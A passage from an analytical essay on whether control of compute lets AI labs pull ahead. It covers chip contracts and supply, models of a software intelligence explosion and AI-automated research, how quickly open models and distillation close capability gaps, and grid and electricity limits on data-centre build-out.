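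Long contracts slow the leader down in a similar way. In the auction example, suppose both labs hold their sites on contracts, and a quarter of these expire each year and go to auction. After the leader's budget doubles, its share rises from 67% to 70% in the first year, 72.5% in the second and about 74% in the third, on its way to 80%. Contracts therefore delay concentration, but only if rivals hold them. In 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, as Tunguz reported. That gives existing customers longer protection from being outbid but leaves less for newcomers. Chiam and colleagues asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster of chips and found that other customers had already taken everything.

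A supplier may also want many customers, because a single dominant one could demand lower prices or make its own chips. Five hyperscalers account for about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and most of them already design chips. Huang says Nvidia doesn't pick winners, and that CoreWeave and two similar companies, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are without Nvidia's help. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang funds such companies to create a "multipolar world". Huang denies giving them priority for chips.

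Even if Nvidia does spread its chips among more buyers, it spreads ownership more than use, because a small cloud company that rents its chips to a frontier lab adds to that lab's share of compute, just as a hyperscaler would. Anthropic became a CoreWeave customer in April 2026, and Meta also has a large contract with the company. Suppliers can also favour large buyers. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" because it decides who gets its most advanced wafers, and for now one customer can get more only if another gets less. In 2026 TSMC put AI chips ahead of phone chips.

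Governments could ration compute by limiting how much one company may buy or by reserving part of the grid's new capacity for smaller users. Allowing resale would undo much of the effect, because companies with small allocations could rent them to the leader, as SpaceX did without any rationing. Eső and colleagues suggest that restricting resale may serve consumers better than an efficient auction. Other public rules can favor the leaders. American limits on AI chip exports leave Chinese labs with less compute, which raises the share of the American labs that already lead.

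## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

A lab that can't get more chips can still pull ahead if it makes better use of the ones it has. AI research needs compute because researchers test ideas by training models. AI systems might choose experiments so well that a lab needed far fewer of them, and its models could keep improving on the same chips. But if every idea still has to go through a large training run, even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

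The extreme version of the first outcome is a software intelligence explosion, in which the research loop accelerates without any new hardware.

### When progress would run away

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a lab's progress with the equation

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, K is its research compute and L is its research labour. F combines K and L with the CES formula from the first section, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If it is below one, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

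Now suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does. Research labour becomes

L = H + A·K_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute that runs AI researchers and c is the compute that each of them needs. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. Whether this runs away depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. In the table, γ is the weight on compute, and the last column uses illustrative values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5.

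| Elasticity | Condition for runaway progress | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so progress slows |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1 | 0.9, so progress slows |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so progress runs away |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below one, fixed compute puts a ceiling on F, and extra researchers eventually add nothing. Progress could then accelerate only if φ were above one, but a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, growth in the number of AI researchers can be enough to accelerate progress.

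### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what labs actually bought. A lab that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the elasticity σ determines how much more:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of compute. The data are 27 yearly observations for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When compute was counted directly, the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

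But an experiment large enough to teach a lab something about GPT-2 may be too small to be useful for GPT-4. So they also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing a lab's research compute by the compute it used to train its models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

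A made-up example shows how the same history can imply either a high or a low elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, depending on how compute is measured. A lab doubles its staff at constant wages while the price of compute falls to a tenth, and its research compute and training compute both grow 200-fold. Compute per researcher has grown 100-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies an elasticity of 2. But a frontier-sized experiment now takes 200 times as much compute and costs 20 times as much. The lab can run only as many of these experiments as before, so each researcher gets half as many. Halving after a 20-fold price rise implies an elasticity of about 0.23.

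The gap between the two estimates survives most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran:

| Version | Compute counted directly | Compute counted in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted for other influences on wages, using local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

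They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below one, which by their conditions would rule out an explosion unless φ exceeds one. The practical difference may be small, because with equal weights that elasticity puts the ceiling at roughly 300 times today's pace.

The data are weak. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. The research compute series is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same lab and year that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

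The second estimate depends largely on the assumption that the ratio of research compute to training compute stayed constant. If it did, using the wrong value for the ratio doesn't matter. But if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the regression can measure only how headcount moved with wages and compute prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

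### Whether small experiments are enough

Before there were any estimates for AI labs, researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that inputs often complement each other in the rest of the economy. If the manufacturing estimate of about 0.7 also held for AI research, they argued, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. In reply, Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons to expect a higher number for AI research.

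One objection is that the implied ceiling, about six times today's pace, seems too low. Davidson finds anything below tenfold implausible, since an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could stop bad experiments early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. His view rests on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

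Davidson also notes that estimates of how easily labour can replace capital tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. That takes a factory years, but fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks. The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

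Another of his objections is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to F then grow in proportion to A, so F does too, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant · A^(φ + λ)

The elasticity has dropped out of the equation, so progress now runs away whenever φ + λ is above one, even if compute and labour are strict complements. But this result depends on the compute needed per experiment falling as fast as the compute needed per AI researcher. If the efficiency of experiments grows only with the square root of A, and the elasticity is below one, the slower-growing input limits progress and the exponent is φ + λ/2. With the values from the earlier table, the exponent is 0.9 instead of 1.3, and progress slows.

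If useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, the efficiency gain disappears, because the lab uses better algorithms to train better models and the experiments have to grow with them. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Davidson observes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, which he takes as evidence that such experiments aren't essential. That is a good point, but the labs were also doubling or tripling their staff each year, which may have hidden a growing bottleneck.

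Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress helps less when compute is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for pretraining by 2.5 times a year at frontier scale, but by only 1.5 times at small scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which helps a lot when compute is plentiful and relatively little when it isn't. Estimates of how productive AI research has been may therefore count gains that more compute made possible as software progress. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more optimistic reading, that labs found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept getting more compute. If compute stopped growing, labs would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well with less.

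Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) within a year, without additional hardware. He puts the chance that this happens despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%.

### What the labs measured in 2026

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so their data can't show what happened once it did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As recently as May, they had worked fewer hours in total than the people. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown significantly too.

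People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls compute another "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. An episode in August suggests that compute already matters a lot. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the affected teams were using 59% less compute for Astra-class models. Other projects took up about 85% of the freed compute.

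The best outside evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates frontier AI. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other labs' models lowers the estimate of about 2 to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

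METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic's total compute was also growing quickly, so this doesn't show that AI researchers are replacing experiments.

Even with fixed compute, we could not infer much from a doubling of research speed about the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If OpenAI's agent-hours are worth as much as human hours, its research labour has grown about fourfold. The CES formula with equal weights on labour and compute then predicts that research would go 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.8 times at 0.71, 2.0 times at 1 and 2.3 times at 2. All four speedups are well within METR's range of uncertainty.

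Anthropic and an outside group differ widely on how much more productive AI researchers must become to double overall progress. Anthropic's engineers reported that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times that effect, or a 40-fold gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a guess of about fivefold. If labour and compute have equal weights, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.51 for a 40-fold requirement and 0.74 for a fivefold one. Both values are below one, so labour and compute are complements even on the optimistic guess. But both guesses also fit an elasticity of exactly one if labour's weight is 19% for the 40-fold requirement and 43% for the fivefold one.

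Self-reported productivity gains are unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested more directly whether skill can replace experiments. In their benchmark, *TasteVal*, AI models proposed experiments and interpreted the results on eight research tasks, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same tasks under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much chip time as the best human to reach the same score, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4's multiplier was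 0.03. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In their second version, Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and they assume it stays fixed. If AI keeps raising that factor, a fixed supply of chips yields more and more useful experiments, and complementarity holds research back much less. Jaffe and Sherburn's result is some evidence that this can happen, but only for small experiments with quick, clean scores. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. They also measured time saved on one chip, not whether a lab could manage with half as many chips.

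When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it used its chip 1.38 times as efficiently at 53% higher cost, though the margin of error includes no improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than those of human researchers.

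The 2026 evidence makes an elasticity of substitution near zero between researchers and compute hard to believe for small experiments. The evidence is much weaker for frontier training runs, and nobody has produced a better estimate than Whitfill and Wu's two.

### Who would pull ahead

Imagine two labs that both have plenty of AI researchers. The first has twice as much compute, and the second has AI researchers that do ten times as much work. With compute of 2 and 1 and research labour of 100 and 1,000, the CES formula with equal weights gives the following speeds of progress:

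| Elasticity | Lab with twice the compute | Lab with ten times the research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.83 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 14 | 32 |
| 2 | 33 | 266 |

The lab with more compute is faster if the manufacturing figure applies, but the lab with better researchers is faster throughout Davidson's preferred range. So whether the value is 0.7 or 0.9 can determine which lab leads.

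If compute and labour are complements, better researchers give a lab only a temporary lead over a lab with more compute. In Whitfill and Wu's equation with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, a lab with twice the compute of another eventually has algorithms about three times as good (2 to the power λ/(1 − φ)), however far behind it started. This assumes that both labs' compute stays fixed and that they learn nothing from each other.

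If AI researchers and compute are substitutes, a lead in algorithms helps a lab extend that lead. But compute still matters because AI researchers run on chips. A lab with half as much compute as its rival would need to start with algorithms more than six times as good (2^(λ/(φ + λ − 1))) to stay ahead. Being first with a better AI researcher is therefore a strong advantage only if the lab can also run many copies of it.

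*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI development, assumes that the speed of research at a given level of capability rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. It also assumes that, with the same compute, research goes ten times faster with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field than with AI that automates machine-learning engineering. A lab about 30% of the way from the weaker AI to the stronger would therefore do research as fast as a lab at the starting point with four times the compute. Gan did not estimate either relationship. Because the two effects multiply, the model puts no ceiling on research speed, so it can't be used to tell whether scarce compute would eventually stop AI from speeding up its own development.

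A lab like Anthropic, which has strong models but rents most of its chips, has the most to gain from a high elasticity. If the elasticity is low, its lead in research talent lasts only as long as the owners of its chips keep renting to it, and they can charge more as its researchers get better.

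## Whether a lead in compute gives a lasting lead in capability

More compute gives a lab better models, but each extra chip adds less than the one before, and other developers learn to do the same work with fewer chips. A lab with most of the world's compute might therefore have only slightly more capable models.

### Diminishing returns to training

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer with a small fixed budget will end up nearly level with one whose budget grows exponentially. They judge a model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower loss is better. Loss depends on C, the number of operations in training:

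L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss cannot fall below 1.7, because some of what people write is unpredictable however good the model is. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining distance to that floor, so the fifth lowers the loss much less than the first.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000 of compute, or about 10^20 operations. Every year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit, so even if one keeps its spending at $1,000, its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The other also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

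| Year | Yearly budget of the richer developer | Loss above the floor, fixed budget | Loss above the floor, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer is spending 340,000 times as much as the poorer one by year 10. By then the richer developer is so close to the floor that more compute hardly helps, while the poorer one still has plenty of room to improve and gets better chips and algorithms without paying more.

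The timing of the peak depends on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and colleagues put it at about ten years. Their result is less sensitive to a slowdown in spending. If shortages of energy or data stopped the leader's investment from growing after five years, the gap would barely change.

### What a small gap in loss is worth

In year 10 the gap between the two models is less than half its peak, but the poorer developer's model is seven times as far from the floor as the richer developer's, and that ratio keeps growing. Whether the models are converging depends on whether the gap or the ratio matters for the work people want done.

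Gundlach and colleagues offer a test based on how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better. To be right 95% of the time, the judge needs a number of tokens (words or pieces of words) equal to about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. By that formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens at the peak and 30 in year 10. They point out that the number rises, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two, so the models would still be easy to tell apart.

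Long tasks can also magnify small differences in accuracy. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, they perform almost identically on a single step. On a task of 100 steps with no chance to fix mistakes, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. Gundlach and colleagues apply this idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and find that the large developer keeps its advantage for longer as the number of steps increases. The effect would be weaker for an agent that notices and corrects its own errors.

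Their evidence from actual models is mixed. They compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, with the best score among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and the gap shrank very fast. But that comparison shows what users can afford to run. To estimate what a developer with a fixed training budget can build, they had to use parameter count as a rough stand-in for compute, and that gap seemed to stay constant or widen. Scores on any exam also bunch together near the top, even if the models are not equally able.

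The floor may not apply to the way labs now train. Gundlach and colleagues think models converge because they are all approaching the limits of human text. But in reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so it can acquire skills the text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning, or for contests where one AI tries to beat another. Most recent progress at the frontier has come from reasoning models, which labs train partly with reinforcement learning. Since September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

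### Cheaper compute also helps the leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the same fact, that a dollar of compute buys more capability every year, but conclude that the outcome is less equal. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any budget, large or small, buys a better model than before.

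Suppose capability rises by one point for every tenfold increase in effective compute, one developer spends $1 billion and another $10 million, and efficiency improves 3.9-fold a year. The smaller developer matches the leader's current model after about 3.4 years, but the leader improves at the same rate and so stays two points ahead.

If there is a performance ceiling, beyond which extra performance adds nothing useful, the leader stops there and the follower reaches it 3.4 years later. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and an application that has to recognise a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a better model of rare words. Pilz and colleagues add that quickly diminishing returns can have the same effect even without a ceiling. The other paper's floor of 1.7 limits how well a model can predict text. Nobody has found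 a comparable limit on writing software or doing research, so a constant gap describes those skills better than a shrinking one.

The leader also benefits because the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than everyone else and publish less about how they train. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but released almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. The worked case above assumes that both developers get all algorithmic progress. If the one with $1,000 got only the cheaper chips, the gap would peak at about 0.55 in the sixth year and would still be 0.49 in the tenth, more than five times as large as with shared algorithms.

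Real followers will fall somewhere in between, because researchers change employers and rivals often find the same ideas independently. Followers can also get a capability without training for it, by paying for access, stealing a model, or downloading one that its developer has released.

### How far followers trail

The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. Epoch AI had found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap on its index grew from about 7 points to 8, a change within the margin of error.

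Eight points is also about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The four-month figure is shorter because it counts an open model as having caught up once the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too low because open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and because closed labs don't always release their best models.

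*How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 benchmarks, supports the first reason. It puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

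These lags are short compared with the differences in compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations of training. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 less than seven months earlier with about 86 times as much training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 with about 11 times as much as Kimi. Algorithmic progress of 2.8-fold a year would save less than half of the compute over seven months. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Training compute also leaves out earlier experiments and any compute another company used to produce answers for a model to learn from. But even if the figures are far off, cheaper chips and ordinary algorithmic progress would not explain the whole gap.

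The leading labs have also greatly increased their spending on compute without leaving their followers years behind. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI, while open models have stayed a few months behind. This suggests that a lab has to keep expanding just to stay the same number of months ahead. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the followers' compute was growing too.

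### How quickly a new capability gets cheap

A lab that reaches a new level of capability first can charge more for it only briefly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

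The price falls fastest just after a capability level is first reached, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. At the initial rate, the price drops to about a quarter of its starting level within four months, roughly when the open models arrive. That weakens the commercial loop, because each advance earns high margins for only a few months. Some of the decline may be temporary, though. Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the article that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price drop.

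Falling costs help the leading labs as well as the followers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the leading labs' own models are getting cheaper at any given level of performance. In the GPQA example, a newer OpenAI model undercut an older one on price.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that running the best models, meanwhile, costs between 3 and 18 times more each year, as they get larger and reason for longer. A user who wants the best available model therefore needs more compute every year, though last year's capability takes very little. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the frontier.

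### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation may be one reason followers catch up faster than other factors explain. Developers train a smaller "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions. They pay for each difficult answer once and can use it many times. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives this example from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry.

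Distillation is legal and common in many countries, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. Just Security reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the agencies also alleged that developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk and sent requests through many routes to get around restrictions.

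The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, objects that the US advisory contained no evidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. Those details make the accusation more specific, but they don't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

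An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. If so, American labs could lengthen their lead by blocking suspicious accounts. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, a White House official, made a similar argument in April, predicting that capabilities built this way may not last as detection improves. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If they are right, blocking accounts would change little.

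Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader more than it helps it get ahead. A student model can learn only from the teacher model's outputs, and the Reuters review notes that the process can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. To overtake the leader, a follower still has to do its own research, which requires chips that American export controls make harder for Chinese companies to get.

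### What a lead of a few months can do

Two labs with equally good models don't have equal capability if one can run ten times as many copies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grows only three- to fourfold. When capacity is short, the amount of work a lab's AI can do depends on its chips as well as the quality of its model. A rival that copies a leading lab's model catches up in quality, but it still needs comparable hardware to do as much work with it.

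Followers can win customers without the best model, however. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, showing that Chinese models were used more each week than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September 2026. OpenRouter's users are free to switch and care about price, so they are a poor sample of all AI customers. But where a model a few months behind the frontier is good enough, a leader can't count on its lead to bring in revenue.

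In direct contests, a small advantage can be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit, and lawsuits, where one side's argument has to beat the other's. They also note that a leader may use a temporary advantage to build something more lasting, such as a product that customers find hard to leave. Gundlach and colleagues warn that while a few developers are far ahead, small groups can accumulate power and influence.

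The measured lag may also leave out the most important models, because a lab can use its best system for its own research before selling access to it, or without ever selling access. Such a model doesn't appear in Epoch AI's index, and nobody can distil it through a customer account. The gap between what leaders and followers can use to build their next models could therefore be longer than four months, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

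The value of a lead of a few months depends on the speed of progress. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient each year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as much compute. If AI systems doing the research made progress ten times as fast and followers still needed four months to catch up, the same lead would be equivalent to about 31 times as much compute. If those systems also made the followers' lag ten times shorter, the figure would return to 1.4. A short lag therefore keeps the leader's advantage small only if it shrinks as fast as progress accelerates, and every measurement of the lag so far comes from a period when humans did most of the research.

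## How far electricity limits the build-out

A lab that wants to run ten times as many copies of its model needs electricity for the extra chips. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, an essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Jensen Huang saying that he expects power to limit every future data centre. Gillett adds that the heads of all the major AI companies want more power than they can get. Executives who want faster permits have a reason to complain about power shortages, but the measured delays mostly support them.

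### Energy, power and connection

"Electricity shortage" can refer to three different problems. A country can lack energy, the amount of electricity it produces over a year. It can lack power, the amount its plants can deliver at one moment, such as when demand peaks on a hot afternoon. Or it can have plenty of both and still be unable to serve a new customer because the local lines and transformers are full.

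Suppose a grid has 110 gigawatts (GW) of reliable plants. Demand averages 55 GW, so half of that capacity is idle in an average hour, but demand peaks at 90 GW. The operator keeps 15% more capacity than peak demand in case plants break down, so the plants can safely cover a peak of only 95.7 GW. That leaves about 5.7 GW for new customers. A 10 GW data centre would have to wait for new plants unless it agreed to halve its use during the 100 busiest hours of the year, which would cut its annual electricity use by only 0.6%.

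A data centre needs enough power plants to meet its peak demand, transmission lines to bring the power to the site, transformers to lower the voltage, and the grid operator's permission to connect. Different companies and agencies supply these, each with its own queue, and the site can't open fully until the slowest of the four is ready. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, about as much as 313,000 typical American family homes.

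### Waiting for a connection

Before a new plant or a large customer can join the grid, engineers have to work out how it will change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. Gillett argues that this process is the real bottleneck. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating. These delays affect data centres too, because a utility that can't connect new plants soon has no spare capacity to promise new customers.

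Companies typically ask for a data centre's power within two years. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how they often have to wait longer. For example, a utility may agree to supply 500 megawatts (MW) in 2027, then announce that it can't do so until 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers won't arrive sooner. By then the developer may have posted large deposits or promised to pay for the electricity whether or not it uses it. In many cases the utility pays no penalty for being late.

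Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that the industry is out of practice at building. American utilities built so much in the 1980s and 1990s that they had spare capacity for decades, and demand hardly grew between 2000 and 2023.

Texas has the most striking queue. At the end of 2024, developers had asked ERCOT, the state's grid operator, to connect 63 GW of large loads (very big electricity users). The figure was 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and in June 2026 ERCOT (2026) put it at 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The table combines figures from Vegas (2026), *ERCOT Update*, a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, and lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides.

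| Large loads in Texas | GW | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 498 | July 2026 |
| Eligible for ERCOT's first combined study | 205 | July 2026 |
| Approved to draw power | 9.0 | March 2026 |
| Operating | 3.9 | March 2026 |
| For comparison, record demand from all users in Texas | 85.5 | August 2023 |

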